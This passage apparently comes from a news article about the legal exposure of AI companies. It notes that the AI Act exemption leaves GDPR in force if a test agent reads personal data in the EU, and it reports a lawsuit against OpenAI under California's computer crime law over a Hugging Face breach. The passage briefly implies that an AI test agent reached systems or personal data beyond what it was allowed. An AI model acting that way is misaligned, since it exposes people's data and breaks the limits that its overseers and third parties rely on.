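The AI Act's exemption doesn't exempt the companies from other laws. The GDPR has no general exemption for testing AI models, so a data protection authority could still investigate if a test agent read personal data in the EU. In the United States, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".
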